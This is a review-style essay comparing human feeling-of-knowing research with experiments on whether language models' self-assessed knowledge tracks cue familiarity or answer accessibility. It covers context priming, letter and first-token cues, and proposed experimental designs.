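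One defense of direct access is that people may detect a stored answer that is wrong. If a student has learned that Sydney is the capital of Australia, a memory monitor could correctly detect that stored answer. In Koriat's third experiment, students who failed to recall an answer listed any fragments they could. Later, they said whether the option they chose in the recognition test was the one they had been looking for. When they had been looking for a wrong option, 51% of their fragments fitted it and 31% fitted the correct answer. There were only 19 such cases, but they suggest that some misleading judgments are about an answer other than the correct one. Koriat's results are therefore stronger evidence against a monitor that detects the correct answer than against one that detects whatever answer a person has stored.

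The third experiment also tested whether a question that draws many answers brings fragments to mind when recall fails. Students listed an average of 0.38 fragments for these questions and 0.17 for questions that drew few answers. Even when they listed none, their judgments were higher for questions that usually drew more answers. Koriat's explanation assumes that people can't report everything that comes to mind. But he chose the questions by the answers they drew, without matching the familiarity of their terms, so cue familiarity could also have produced the difference.

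### Learning about imaginary animals

With invented material, an experimenter can control what people learn about each item. *TOTimals* (Smith, Brown and Balfour, 1991) introduced a procedure in which participants study pictures of imaginary animals with their names, then later try to recall the names from the pictures. It was designed to produce tip-of-the-tongue states, in which someone can't recall a word but feels it is about to come. In two experiments, participants reported these states at rates of up to 45%. The experience is stronger than the usual feeling of knowing, but it raises the same question of whether people sense the missing word or infer that they know it.

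Schwartz and Smith (1997), in *The retrieval of related information influences tip-of-the-tongue states*, varied how much participants learned about each animal. According to Koriat and Levy-Sadot, participants reported more tip-of-the-tongue states when a picture was added, but not when facts about the animal's diet and size were added.

The effect of pictures supports the accessibility account with experimental evidence, whereas the letter strings provided only a correlation. The result for diet and size is a problem for any version of the account in which all related information counts equally. People may have remembered the pictures better than the facts, or a picture may seem more relevant to whether one knows an animal's name. Either explanation would reconcile the result with the account, but testing either would require measuring what people retrieved and how they used it, not just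 how much they had studied.

### Crossing familiarity with accessibility

Koriat and Levy-Sadot were the first to vary cue familiarity and accessibility independently in a study of the feeling of knowing. They started from a question asking which state Yale is in. Students who gave no answer estimated a 45% chance of recognizing the right one, but only 8% did. When the same question was about the College of William and Mary, students gave no answers and felt that they didn't know. Both questions have the same possible answers, the names of US states. Koriat and Levy-Sadot concluded that people start to consider possible answers only if the subject of the question is familiar.

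Psychologists wrote sets of four questions. One set asked who composed or who choreographed either "Swan Lake" or "The Legend of Joseph". Changing the ballet varied how familiar the cue was, while changing the profession varied how accessible possible answers were, because people can think of more composers than choreographers. In a preliminary study, 30 students gave the familiar subjects an average familiarity rating of 9.0 out of 10 and the unfamiliar ones 2.8. In 40 seconds, students could list about seven members of large categories, such as composers, but only two members of small ones, such as choreographers.

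In the main experiment, 40 other students tried to answer questions from 18 such sets. They then estimated, on a scale from 25% to 100%, their chance of choosing the right answer from four options. The average judgments below are calculated from the overall averages and test statistics that Koriat and Levy-Sadot report.

| Subject of the question | Category of the answer | Average judgment | Answers recognized |
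|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar ("Swan Lake") | Large (composers) | 55% | 30.5% |
| Familiar ("Swan Lake") | Small (choreographers) | 43% | 26.7% |
| Unfamiliar ("The Legend of Joseph") | Large (composers) | 34% | 20.8% |
| Unfamiliar ("The Legend of Joseph") | Small (choreographers) | 32% | 32.4% |

Overall, a familiar subject raised the judgment by 16 points and a large category by 7. The two effects interacted, so a large category added about 12 points when the subject was familiar but only about 2 when it was not. The pattern was similar when students had given no answer.

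The students had recalled more correct answers to the questions that received the highest judgments, as direct access would also predict. Koriat and Levy-Sadot therefore looked separately at eight sets of questions that nobody had answered correctly. The interaction remained. A large category raised judgments by about 13 points for familiar subjects and 3 for unfamiliar ones. The recognition results give little support to the possibility that students had these answers in memory but couldn't recall them. Across all the questions, students recognized 27.6% of the answers, close to the 25% expected from guessing, and they did best on the kind of question that received the lowest judgments.

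Having more candidates appears to raise the judgment, even though it also makes the right one harder to pick out. Schreiber and Nelson (1998) found the opposite effect in experiments with word lists, where cues linked to more words received lower judgments. Koriat and Levy-Sadot consider this discrepancy unresolved.

Their manipulation of accessibility may also have changed how familiar the question's wording was. "Composer" is probably a more familiar word than "choreographer", and the familiarity ratings covered the ballet, not the profession. Students may also have reasoned that they generally know more about composers. Either effect could raise their judgments without any composer's name coming to mind. But the students' answers support the accessibility account. They gave more answers, right or wrong, for the large categories when the subject was familiar, but not reliably more when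 it was unfamiliar, which matches the pattern of the judgments.

### Fast and slow judgments

If people judge first by familiarity and only later by the results of a search, category size should have little effect on a fast judgment. Koriat and Levy-Sadot tested this by asking 60 students to say yes or no to whether they could choose the right answer from two options. Half responded as soon as they had read the question, taking 2.2 seconds on average. The other half had to think for ten seconds. In another experiment, 20 students saw their response time after each question and tried to respond faster, which reduced the average to 1.7 seconds.

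| Time before the judgment | "Yes" to familiar / unfamiliar subjects | "Yes" to large / small categories |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 69.5% / 27.9% | 57.0% / 40.4% |
| About 2.2 seconds | 60.3% / 21.9% | 47.6% / 34.6% |
| About 1.7 seconds | 67.8% / 35.2% | 55.4% / 47.6% |

Familiarity had the larger effect at every speed, but category size also affected the fastest judgments, contrary to the prediction. The two factors interacted significantly after ten seconds but not in either fast condition. This pattern is consistent with the idea that accessibility depends on familiarity only once a search has begun, but the interaction did not differ significantly between the ten-second and 2.2-second groups, so the data don't establish that the extra time changed how the factors combine.

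Response times in the 2.2-second group also suggest that familiarity and accessibility work differently. Students said yes about a quarter of a second faster when the subject was familiar. A large category slowed their "no" responses by about a fifth of a second, perhaps because more possibilities came to mind before they could reject the question. The 1.7-second group showed similar but weaker trends.

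### The two-stage model

Koriat and Levy-Sadot propose a combined account in which a person's judgment depends first on familiarity and then on the results of a search. If a question feels very unfamiliar, the person may say "don't know" at once without searching. If they do search, their judgment doesn't at first depend on whether the candidates and fragments that come to mind are correct or agree with one another. Later they may reason about the content, for example by rejecting a candidate who lived in the wrong century.

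Under the original model, accessibility should not affect very fast judgments and should have little or no effect when the subject is unfamiliar, but it had some effect in both cases. To explain this, Koriat and Levy-Sadot distinguish the results of a deliberate search from looser associations that arise automatically while a person reads the question. On this view, the word "composer" brings up more associations than "choreographer" before the person starts searching for an answer.

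This addition fits the results, but Koriat and Levy-Sadot made it after seeing them and did not measure the automatic associations separately. It also makes the two cue-based accounts harder to tell apart, because if associations can influence a judgment within two seconds, a fast judgment no longer shows that a person used familiarity alone.

The interaction is also uncertain. In the imaginary-animal experiments, Schwartz and Smith crossed similar factors and found that accessibility affected tip-of-the-tongue states only when the cue was unfamiliar, the reverse of what the two-stage model predicts. Koriat and Levy-Sadot could not explain the difference. The evidence that both factors matter is therefore stronger than the evidence that familiarity must come first.

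### The evidence for direct access

People often know something about a word they can't recall. Brown and McNeill (1966), in *The "Tip of the Tongue" Phenomenon*, read out definitions of rare English words and produced several hundred tip-of-the-tongue states. Before people recalled the word, they knew some of its letters, how many syllables it had and which syllable carried the main stress. This knowledge was more accurate the closer they were to recalling the word. Smith and colleagues found that participants who had an imaginary animal's name on the tip of the tongue were better at giving its first letter and at recognizing it than participants who could not recall the name and had no such feeling.

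People's judgments also partly distinguish right answers from wrong ones. In Koriat's first experiment with general-knowledge questions, judgments averaged 95% after right answers and 84% after wrong ones. Koriat acknowledges that direct access could explain this, but the right answers may also have come to mind more easily.

These findings are consistent with people detecting the target itself in memory, but most are correlational. A well-learned name usually produces more fragments and faster retrieval, so people could instead be inferring from these signs that the name is in memory.

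Theories of why recall fails also leave open where the feeling that accompanies the failure comes from. *Mnemonic factors associated with the tip-of-the-tongue phenomenon* describes one theory in which the meaning of a name becomes active but its sound does not, because the connections between them are weak. The stored name is central to this explanation, but the feeling could still be an inference. *Image Clarity Affects Tip-of-the-Tongue Rates for Faces* presents inference from whatever information is accessible as the current theory of tip-of-the-tongue states.

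A more direct test would change the target's strength in memory without changing the cue or anything else that comes to mind. Target priming comes closest, and it often improved recall without raising the feeling of knowing. But Koriat points out that even on his account, priming the target should raise the feeling of knowing only if it makes the question bring up more material before the whole answer appears. If a prime instead makes the answer appear all at once, recall improves, but people who still can't recall the answer have no extra fragments to judge by.

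## Can familiar words in a prompt raise a model's judgment without supplying the answer?

An experimenter can prime a language model by putting extra text before the question. The model processes the text and the question together, so the text can affect both its answer and its judgment. As with people, text that makes a question more familiar may also make it easier to answer.

By 2022, researchers knew that added text could raise a model's estimate of its own knowledge. They had trained a model with 52 billion weights to estimate the probability that it would answer correctly. When they asked which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, the model's estimate was 18%. The estimate rose to 78% when they put an encyclopedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the question. The article contained the answer, so the increase was justified and reveals little about familiarity.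 But on math problems, hints that led to a wrong solution also raised the model's estimate somewhat.

### The context experiment

Fu and colleagues added text to trivia questions, excluding any text that contained the correct answer. They used 1,460 questions from a pool of 5,000 in TriviaQA, a large trivia dataset. They tested Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with about 7 billion weights, which they had trained further to judge whether it could answer a question. Each question appeared in six conditions.

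| Text before the question | Average J | Change in J | Answered correctly | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.599 | | 40.8% | |
| Unrelated words | 0.184 | −0.415 | 42.4% | +1.6 |
| Related words | 0.674 | +0.075 | 47.8% | +7.0 |
| Unrelated sentences | 0.298 | −0.301 | 43.6% | +2.8 |
| Related sentences, correct | 0.677 | +0.078 | 51.0% | +10.2 |
| Related sentences, incorrect | 0.772 | +0.173 | 39.7% | −1.1 |

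Related words raised J by 0.075, but they also raised accuracy by 7 percentage points. Any of the accounts can explain the rise in J, since even a model that judged its own memory perfectly should have become more confident when it could answer more of the questions.

Incorrect related sentences are more informative. They raised J by 0.173, more than twice as much, while accuracy fell by 1.1 points, a net loss of about 16 correct answers. The fall may be chance, but the model clearly did not get better at answering, so J should not have risen if it measured only how accessible the correct answer was.

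Both the correct and incorrect sentences are about the question's topic, but J was 0.095 higher after the incorrect ones, even though the model's accuracy was 11.3 points lower. The filtering may explain part of the difference in J. Fu and colleagues removed any sentence that stated the correct answer, but an incorrect sentence could still state a complete wrong answer. For the question about the golfing term for one stroke under par, it might read "One stroke under par is an eagle." This sentence repeats the question's terms and also supplies an answer, so both cue familiarity and accessibility predict a higher judgment.

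Another analysis by Fu and colleagues suggests that wrong answers affect J even without added text. They drew 16 answers to each question in the pool and kept the 1,149 questions for which all 16 were wrong. J averaged 0.41 where the wrong answers varied most and 0.81 where they were nearly all the same. However, the overall correlation between consistency and J was weak, at 0.24, and only 31 questions were in the most consistent group. Questions on familiar subjects may also draw more consistent answers, so this result does not isolate the effect of accessibility either.

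The context experiment used only one model, which had been trained to judge its own knowledge. Fu and colleagues did not run the test on the original model, so they acknowledge that they can't tell whether the training created this sensitivity to context or whether it was already there. They also report average J for each condition without separating the questions the model got right from those it got wrong. The added text may have shifted all judgments by a similar amount, as cue priming did in Hanczakowski's experiments, or made them worse at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

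No condition simply repeated the question's own terms. The related text introduced words that weren't in the question, and these could suggest answers. The experiment shows that topical text can raise a model's judgment without improving its accuracy, but it doesn't show that familiarity alone can do so.

### Why unrelated text lowers the judgment

Unrelated words had the largest effect in the table. They reduced average J from 0.599 to 0.184, while accuracy rose slightly. Fu and colleagues emphasize the gap of 0.490 between related and unrelated words, but about 85% of that gap is the drop caused by the unrelated words. Related words increased the model's confidence by only 0.075, so the gap alone could make their effect look much larger than it was.

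None of the accounts predicts this drop, because the questions' terms were as familiar as before and the model could still answer about as many questions. The model may treat the added text as a source it should use, in which case its judgment may partly reflect whether the text is useful.

Models that weren't specially trained to make these judgments behave similarly. In *Investigating the Factual Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models with Retrieval Augmentation*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2023) asked models whether they could answer a question or would give up, and used a separate prompt to collect their answers. They supplied ten documents with each question and also let the models use their own knowledge. The first figure in each cell is the share of questions on which the model gave up, and the second is the share it answered correctly.

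| Model | No documents | Closely related documents without the answer | Random documents without the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-003 | 29% / 27% | 18% / 10% | 88% / 23% |
| ChatGPT | 57% / 33% | 42% / 16% | 91% / 25% |
| GPT-4 | 15% / 35% | 39% / 22% | 71% / 34% |
| Llama 2 | 7% / 17% | 31% / 9% | 93% / 13% |

Random documents barely affected GPT-4's accuracy, but they raised the share of questions it gave up on from 15% to 71%. These are old models, and their exact rates may not apply to current ones. Still, the results show that the drop in the context experiment is not just a product of Fu's training.

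An instruction can make a model abstain from questions it could otherwise answer. *In RAG We Trust?* (2026) gave a model three true passages on other subjects and told it to answer only from the supplied text. The model abstained in all 147 runs, although it had answered 83.7% of the questions correctly without any text. Because it was following an instruction, its abstention is not evidence that it judged that it lacked the knowledge. Experimenters who want a judgment about memory therefore have to tell the model that it may answer from memory.

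Unrelated text might also make a model less likely to say "yes" to any question. *When Irrelevant Text Matters* (2026) reports that, in most settings, models that answer questions about images said "yes" less often when text unrelated to the image was added. A general shift like this would lower J even if the model's estimate of its knowledge stayed the same.

Unrelated text does not always reduce confidence. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *NOVA*, gave two models a passage that contained the correct answer, either alone or with two unhelpful passages. The models reported higher average confidence when the unhelpful passages were present, even when those passages were unrelated to the question. Unlike in Fu's setup, the models always had the answer in the prompt, reasoned before replying, and gave their confidence together with the answer. The added passages also made the prompt longer,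 so the models may have responded to its length.

### Topical text and wrong answers

The closely related documents in Ren's experiment roughly correspond to Fu's incorrect sentences. They did not contain the correct answer but were likely to mention other people, places or dates that could pass for it. With these documents, text-davinci-003 and ChatGPT gave up less often, although their accuracy fell by more than half. GPT-4 and Llama 2 gave up more often. It is unclear whether Mistral gave up more or less often, because Ren and colleagues report two different rates for it without documents, 49.8% and 69.8%. Topical text can thus make ordinary models more likely to judge that they can answer while making their answers worse, but it does not do so in every model.

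In *LLM Microscope*, Liu, Jain and colleagues (2025) compared relevant text that supported the correct answer with a slightly altered version that supported a wrong one. Four models rated their confidence from 0 to 100 before answering. They answered between 82% and 89% of the questions correctly with the original text, and between 30% and 36% with the altered text. On average, though, they gave higher ratings with the original text for only 21% of the questions. They weren't necessarily more confident with the altered text on the rest, because many of those ratings may have been ties. When the researchers compared the original text with text on another subject, the models gave higher ratings with the original for 79% of the questions. The ratings therefore depended much more on whether the text was relevant than on whether it was true.

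These comparisons either change the topic and the available answers together or change only whether an available answer is true. An experimenter can separate topic from answer by keeping the text on topic and varying whether it offers an answer. Setiawan (2026) did this with three small models in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*. In one condition, all five passages were related to the question but contained no correct answer. In another, one of the five stated a wrong answer that Setiawan had substituted for the correct one. The prompt told the models to abstain if the passages didn't contain enough information. They answered at most 3% of the questions in the first condition and 41.6% in the second. Of the answers in the second condition, 63% repeated the planted error and 3% were correct.

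Related passages alone did not make these models willing to answer, but a planted answer did. This result fits answer accessibility better than cue familiarity. However, the prompt told the models to use only the passages, so they were mainly deciding whether the passages contained an answer. Willingness to answer is also a different measure from asking models to judge whether they know the answer.

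*CLADE* (Rayeed, Stewart and Ma, 2026) tested models both with and without a page of text about a drug. Each question asked which disease the drug treats or should not treat, and offered five diseases and the option "Not enough information to tell." A page that mentions neither the disease nor its broader family makes the drug more familiar without supplying the answer. After reading such a page, three models with 7 to 8 billion weights chose the "Not enough information" option 28.5 points more often, on average, than they did with no text. When the page named the family, the increase was only 14.7 points.

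The two kinds of page were paired with different questions, so Rayeed and colleagues also compared two edits of pages for the same 130 questions. One edit deleted every sentence that named the disease, and the other replaced the disease's name with that of its family, such as "hyperlipidemia" for "familial hyperlipidemia". The models abstained 17.4 points less often with the family name than with the deletion. Wrong answers rose by 5.1 points, so correct answers must have risen by about 12. The family name was part of the answer, so a text can help a model answer correctly without ever stating the full answer.

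These results weaken the idea that any mention of a question's subject makes a model more confident. They do not refute the cue familiarity account, because a page about the drug also prompts the model to look for the answer there. If the answer is missing, the model has a new reason to abstain, which may hide any effect of familiarity.

### A cleaner test

A cleaner experiment would use short word lists instead of passages and include the condition that Fu and colleagues left out. The golf question can serve as an example.

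| Text before the question | Example | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| None | | Baseline |
| The question's own terms | par, term, stroke, golfing | Repeats the cue without adding content |
| Terms from another question | system, planet, solar, largest | Measures the effect of adding any text |
| Wrong answers | bogey, eagle, albatross, par | Supplies candidates but not the correct one |
| Wrong answers and the correct one | bogey, eagle, albatross, birdie | Checks whether the model uses the text |

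All the lists have the same number of words, and the experimenter should also match their length in tokens. Each list of question terms appears once before its own question and once before another, so the second and third conditions contain the same words overall and differ only in whether the list matches the question. The list of wrong answers unavoidably makes golf more familiar too, so its effect counts as evidence for accessibility only if it is larger than the effect of the question's own terms.

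Suppose a model's average judgment, J, is 0.60 with no added text, 0.50 when the prompt includes another question's terms, and 0.58 when it repeats the question's own terms. Repetition raises J by 0.08 compared with other text of the same length, but J is still 0.02 lower than with no added text. The first comparison is needed to remove the general effect of adding text, and the second to show whether repetition makes the model more confident than it would ordinarily be.

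Unrelated text can affect a model's answers, so the choice of baseline matters. *The Intrusion Pathway* (2026) traces how irrelevant words at the start of a prompt can bring associated information into the computation of an answer. *From Evidence to Belief* (2025) compares unrelated text from the question's own field with text from a different field, such as math problems placed before trivia questions. Text from the different field changed confidence and accuracy less, relative to a prompt with no added text. This result is hard to reconcile with the large drops Fu and Ren found after unrelated text. Experimenters should therefore check that their conclusion holds with at least two kinds of neutral text.

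Searching the text for the correct answer is a necessary first check for leaks. The search should cover alternative names and spellings, as Setiawan's did, but it will miss texts that imply the answer without stating it. In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) compared methods on 115 examples that people had labeled by whether the text was sufficient to answer the question. Searching for the answer found only 76% of the texts labeled sufficient, while a language model given one worked example found 94% without seeing the correct answer.

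Even a text that isn't enough by itself can narrow the choice, as the disease families did. Researchers can also test for this by replacing the subject in both the question and the text with an invented name, so that the model can't know the answer from training. If the text still improves the model's answers, it gives away information about the answer. If it helps only with the real name, it probably helps the model retrieve what it has stored. This test could show which explanation applies to Fu's correct related sentences, which raised accuracy by 10 points even after the search for answers.

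The experimenter should measure accuracy under every prompt, since even repeating the question's terms might help the model answer. The model should give its judgment and its answer in separate conversations, as in Park's study, but both need the same added text and the same permission to answer from memory. *In RAG We Trust?* could not fully match this permission across its conditions, because an instruction to answer only from the text makes no sense when there is no text.

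Average accuracy can stay the same while some answers improve and others get worse. Sampling several answers to each question reveals these changes. The most useful questions are those the model gets wrong every time, both with and without the added text. If J rises on these questions, better access to the correct answer is an unlikely explanation. The wrong answers also show whether the text led the model to produce new candidates or to give one answer more consistently. If repeated terms raise J without changing these answers, cue familiarity becomes a better explanation than accessibility, although the model may still have retrieved content that doesn't appear in its answers.

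To detect a general shift away from "yes", half of the judgment prompts can ask whether the model would get the question wrong. A real increase in judged knowledge should then produce fewer "yes" answers to those prompts and more to the others. The model should also judge before writing out any reasoning, because added text may otherwise affect the judgment by changing how the model reasons. In *Uncovering Superficial Cues That Affect Confidence in LLM Reasoning*, Ozaki, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) identified phrases that went with high confidence, such as "looking" and "options hmm", and told seven models either to avoid them or to use them. Both instructions changed the models' confidence. For Qwen2.5, avoiding the phrases also raised accuracy from 27% to 50%, so the instruction affected more than confidence.

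### A prime that stays in view

People in the priming experiments could no longer see the word list when they made their judgments, and they could forget a word while its familiarity remained. A model, however, can still draw directly on the text in its prompt while producing its judgment.

A visible prime can therefore act as information about the task. People usually put text in a prompt because it is relevant to their question, and a model that has learned this may treat a list of golf terms as a sign that it has the information it needs. Its judgment would then rise because the text seems helpful, even if the question is no more familiar to it. The model may instead detect that the list only repeats the question and discount it, as people can. Finding no effect would therefore not rule out familiarity.

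An experimenter can test for this by describing the same words as possibly useful in one prompt and as a random list to ignore in another. *When Irrelevant Text Matters* found that unrelated text usually had a larger effect when the prompt presented it as possibly related to the image. If repeated terms raise J only when the prompt presents them as useful, the model is probably treating them as evidence. If J still rises when the prompt says to ignore them, the rise is easier to attribute to familiarity, though models do not always follow such instructions.

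The words could also appear in an earlier task, as they did in experiments with people. The model might rate the pleasantness of "golf" and "par", answer several unrelated questions, and then judge whether it knows the golfing term. The words would seem less like help with the question, but they would still be in the conversation.

With an open model, researchers can go further by blocking the judgment's direct connections to the earlier words while leaving the question's connections to them intact. Any remaining effect of the earlier words would have to pass through the model's processing of the question. This is closer to what psychologists mean by a familiar cue, but the question's words could still carry associated content from the earlier words, including possible answers. Researchers have to change a model's weights to give it past exposure to a text without leaving any of that text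 in the prompt.

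## Can access to the answer change while the question stays the same?

Context words can make a question both more familiar and easier to answer. An experiment can instead keep the question the same and supply a small part of the answer, much like target priming in people. If the model then rated itself more likely to know the answer, that would favor answer accessibility over cue familiarity as the explanation.

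### The first letter of a missing word

Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried this manipulation on vocabulary in *Knowing Without Naming*. They gave 2,406 dictionary definitions (1,503 English and 903 Chinese) to six open models with 7 to 72 billion weights and asked for the word that each definition describes. One of the models had reworded the definitions beforehand so that no model could answer by reciting a dictionary entry.

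Each model tried each word 21 times, once with its most probable answer and 20 times with answers sampled according to their probabilities. Xia and colleagues counted a word as failed only if neither it nor an accepted alternative appeared in any of the 21 attempts. The models failed on 15% to 29% of the English words and 57% to 72% of the Chinese ones. For nearly all of the failed words, they then supplied the correct first letter, or the first character in Chinese, and collected new answers.

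For example, one definition described the belief that countries should manage their international relations independently. The largest Qwen2.5 model answered "isolationism" all 21 times. When the prompt added that the word begins with "u", the model answered "unilateralism" in all 20 samples. It never gave that answer in 20 further attempts without the letter, or with a wrong letter.

Most cases were less clear than this one. A model that has failed 21 times may still succeed later by chance. For example, a word a model produces 10% of the time will be absent from 20 random samples about 12% of the time. Xia and colleagues therefore ran the original prompt 20 more times without any letter and used this matched retry as the baseline.

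| Prompt after the 21 failures | English words produced | Chinese words produced |
|---|---|---|
| Same prompt again (matched retry) | 11.2% | 4.5% |
| Correct first letter or character added | 61.6% | 34.3% |
| Wrong first letter or character added | 4.8% | 1.3% |

Compared with the retry, the correct letter raised production by 50.3 percentage points in English, and the correct character raised it by 29.8 points in Chinese (both calculated from unrounded rates). Every model improved in both languages. A wrong letter lowered production below the retry rate, as expected if the models follow the hint, because a word that begins with "u" can't be the answer to a prompt that asks for one beginning with "s". The gain over the retry is therefore a fairer measure of the correct letter's effect than the gap between the correct and wrong letters.

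A definition may also fit several words, and the model might then use the letter only to work out which one the experimenter wants. Three annotators checked 640 of the failed English definitions and judged, by majority vote, that 330 fit only one word. The gain from the letter was 50.5 points for these definitions and 50.1 for the rest, so ambiguity does not explain the gain.

### Retrieval or a narrower search?

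The letter could help a model retrieve a word it has already linked to the definition. It could also help the model search all the words it has learned for one that fits both the definition and the letter. Xia and colleagues tried to tell these two effects apart by giving the first letters of other targets.

When given the first letter of a made-up word, the models produced that word in none of 1,600 English cases and one of 1,596 Chinese cases. They were therefore not just assembling plausible strings of letters. But the prompt asked for a real word, so a search through known words would also have missed the made-up ones.

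The researchers also used the first letters of decoys, real words related to the definition but not correct answers. The models produced the decoy in 14% to 21% of English cases and 11% to 29% of Chinese ones. Under equal scoring rules, they produced the correct word 2.0 to 2.9 times as often as the decoy in English and 1.6 to 2.0 times as often in Chinese. Both explanations predict this difference, because the decoys fit the definitions less well.

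The most informative comparison used only decoys that fit the definition as well as the correct word did. In English, the models produced the correct word in 62% of cases and the decoy in 33%, which is easier to explain by retrieval than by constrained search. But this comparison rests on only 44 definitions, and the 95% interval for the difference runs from 8 to 48 points. In Chinese, the rates were almost equal, at 32% and 31%. Xia and colleagues conclude that their controls cannot separate retrieval from constrained search.

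Whether the model found the word by searching matters little for answer accessibility, because the model can produce the word when given the letter and could not without it. It matters more for direct access, because if the model did search, there may have been no strong link between the definition and the word for a memory monitor to detect.

The models could produce some of the words without being given any letter. When Xia and colleagues told them to think step by step, production rose by 31.1 points in English over a retry with the same number of attempts, but by only 5.8 points in Chinese.

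### First tokens and model size

Letter cues helped little with other kinds of facts. Xia and colleagues repeated the procedure with 300 questions on capital cities, chemical elements and two-digit multiplication. Of the answers that the models had failed to produce but could pick out of four options, they recovered 2.0% with the correct cue and 1.3% with a wrong one.

A larger cue works much better on trivia. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) started the model's reply with the first token of the correct answer and let the model continue. They tested 16 open models, from 270 million to 72 billion weights, on three sets of English questions. Their main results exclude questions with single-token answers, because the cue would reveal the whole answer.

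The token corrected between 40% and 49% of errors in 13 of the models, and between 22% and 33% in the three weakest. Larger models made fewer errors, but the token corrected a similar share of them. The smallest Llama model, with 1 billion weights, got 8,160 of 12,253 questions wrong, and the token corrected 44% of these. The largest Llama model, with 70 billion, got 3,058 wrong, and the token corrected 47%. A random token in the same position lowered accuracy in all 16 models, by 22.7 points on average.

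Several differences could explain why this cue helped with facts when a letter did not. A token can contain several letters or a whole word. Sok and colleagues also counted an answer as failed after one attempt instead of 21, so they included easier cases. And a first digit gives little information about the product of two numbers.

A first token also gives the model information. Someone who is told that the host city of the 1900 Olympics begins with "P" can guess Paris without knowing it. But many of the corrected answers seem to have been available already. The 8-billion-parameter Llama model also tried each question 16 times without the cue, reasoning step by step. At least one attempt was right for 77% of the errors that the token had corrected, compared with 59% of all its errors.

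Access also appears to be a matter of degree. The token corrected about two-thirds of the errors where it had been the model's second to fifth choice for starting the answer, but under a third of those where it had ranked below the top thousand.

### What happened to the judgments

Before the models tried to name a word, Xia and colleagues asked them how confident they were, from 0 to 100, that they could pick it out of four options. The researchers also asked for a yes-or-no answer and recorded the probability of "yes". The table compares these judgments with other ways of predicting whether the model would name the word. Each range covers several models in both languages.

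| Basis for the prediction | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Spoken rating from 0 to 100 | 0.50–0.59 |
| Probability of "yes" before answering | 0.52–0.70 |
| Probe on the model's activations | 0.58–0.72 |
| Model's probability that the answer it gave is correct | 0.72–0.84 |
| Variation among 20 sampled answers | 0.73–0.81 |
| Average failure of the other five models on the same word | 0.86–0.93 |

The model's stated ratings were at or close to chance, even with a prompt to use the whole scale. The probability of "yes" was reliably above chance, but often only slightly. A model can therefore have some information about its upcoming failure that its stated rating does not reflect.

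These scores may understate how good the judgments were, because the prompt asked about recognition and the table measures naming. The models recognized 89% of the English words they had failed to name, so a high rating before a naming failure was often correct for recognition. Xia and colleagues also tested whether the ratings separated the failed words that a model could recognize from those it could not. The spoken ratings again stayed near chance, at 0.48 to 0.56, and the probability of "yes" partly separated the two groups only in English. The English test was weak because each model had at most 41 failed words that it clearly could not recognize.

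The last row of the table makes the better scores harder to interpret. A predictor that used only other models' failures did better than every probe. In Chinese, even a predictor based on simple features such as word frequency and length beat every probe, scoring 0.73 to 0.75. Much of what a probe detects may therefore be how hard a word is for models in general.

The predictor has an advantage, though, because it uses other models' graded answers. Its success shows how much of a model's failure an outsider could predict, but not whether the model's own judgment relies on the same general difficulty. The best test of that would use words that some models can name and others of similar ability cannot.

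After telling a model that its answer was wrong, Xia and colleagues also asked whether it could now give the word, did not know it, or felt it knew the word but couldn't retrieve it (a tip-of-the-tongue state). Models reported this state about as often for words they could recognize as for words they could not. The odds ratio was 1.06 (95% interval 0.75 to 1.50), where 1 means no difference.

How often a model gave this report depended mostly on the model. When asked about all 1,503 English words in new conversations, one of Google's Gemma models gave it 4 times and a Mistral model gave it 1,468 times. Across the 14 models in this comparison, the number of words that a model failed to name but could recognize ranged only from 132 to 521.

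### The missing judgment

Xia and colleagues had models rate their knowledge before trying to answer, or report their state after a failure, but always without the letter. The letter made many answers accessible, but we don't know whether it would have changed the models' judgments. Comparing judgments with and without the letter matters most for separating familiarity from answer accessibility, because the definition is identical in both cases.

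One more set of prompts could fill the gap. The experimenter would show the definition with the correct letter, a wrong letter or no letter, and ask in a separate conversation whether the model can name the word. A wrong letter looks as helpful as the correct one, so it controls for the effect of receiving a hint. If J rises more with the correct letter, familiarity with the definition can't be the reason. If it rises equally with both, the model may be responding to the presence of a hint or to whatever word the letter brings up. Koriat's letter-string results suggest that wrong content could raise J, since people gave higher judgments when they reported more wrong letters. Sampling answers under each wrong letter would help distinguish these explanations, because some letters will bring up a definite wrong word and others won't.

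Sok and colleagues came close to this comparison. They paired questions with the same type of answer, such as two that ask for a city, and had the model continue each question's answer from its correct first token and from its partner's. They used questions for which the model was unlikely to start with the correct token. When the two tokens were about equally probable beforehand, the four models they tested continued more confidently after the correct token in 60% to 67% of cases, where chance is 50%. So the models' processing distinguished correct starts from wrong ones of the same type. But the study measured how certain the model was about the next tokens as it wrote, and didn't ask it whether it knew the answer.

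Judgments do rise when the whole answer is in the prompt, as they did for the Idaho rodeo question. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), the source of that example, also reports that shorter articles raised the judgment more. This may be an effect of accessibility, since the facts are presumably easier to find in a short article. But an article, unlike a single letter, also repeats the question's terms.

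Fu and colleagues had their trained model write out its reasoning for 440 mathematics problems. They then asked it repeatedly whether it could solve each problem, showing it more of that reasoning each time so that its access to a solution grew.

| Reasoning shown | AUROC | Average J for correct solutions minus incorrect ones |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| First 25% | 0.66 | 0.09 |
| First 50% | 0.67 | 0.10 |
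| First 75% | 0.74 | 0.15 |
| All | 0.91 | 0.32 |

The gap in the last column grew as more of the reasoning appeared, most of all with the last quarter. It should have stayed small if wrong content raised the judgment as much as right content. However, a model can check the steps of a calculation, which it can't do with a remembered name. The complete reasoning also usually contains an answer, so the model is then judging an answer it can see. The result resembles the late stage in Koriat and Levy-Sadot's account, when people reason about what has come to mind, more than it resembles a feeling of knowing.

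### Wrong answers that keep coming back

Researchers can vary what is accessible by giving the model part of the correct answer. They can also study questions for which a wrong answer is readily accessible but the correct one is not. These wrong answers are hard to detect. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, separated errors that disappear under some rewording, instruction or sampling setting from confident errors that persist under all of them. Detection methods struggled with the persistent errors, and they flagged both kinds of confident error less often than replies in which the model openly expressed doubt.

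Fu and colleagues analyzed the 1,149 trivia questions that their model got wrong in all 16 samples. For each question, they measured consistency as the share of the 16 answers that matched the most common wrong answer.

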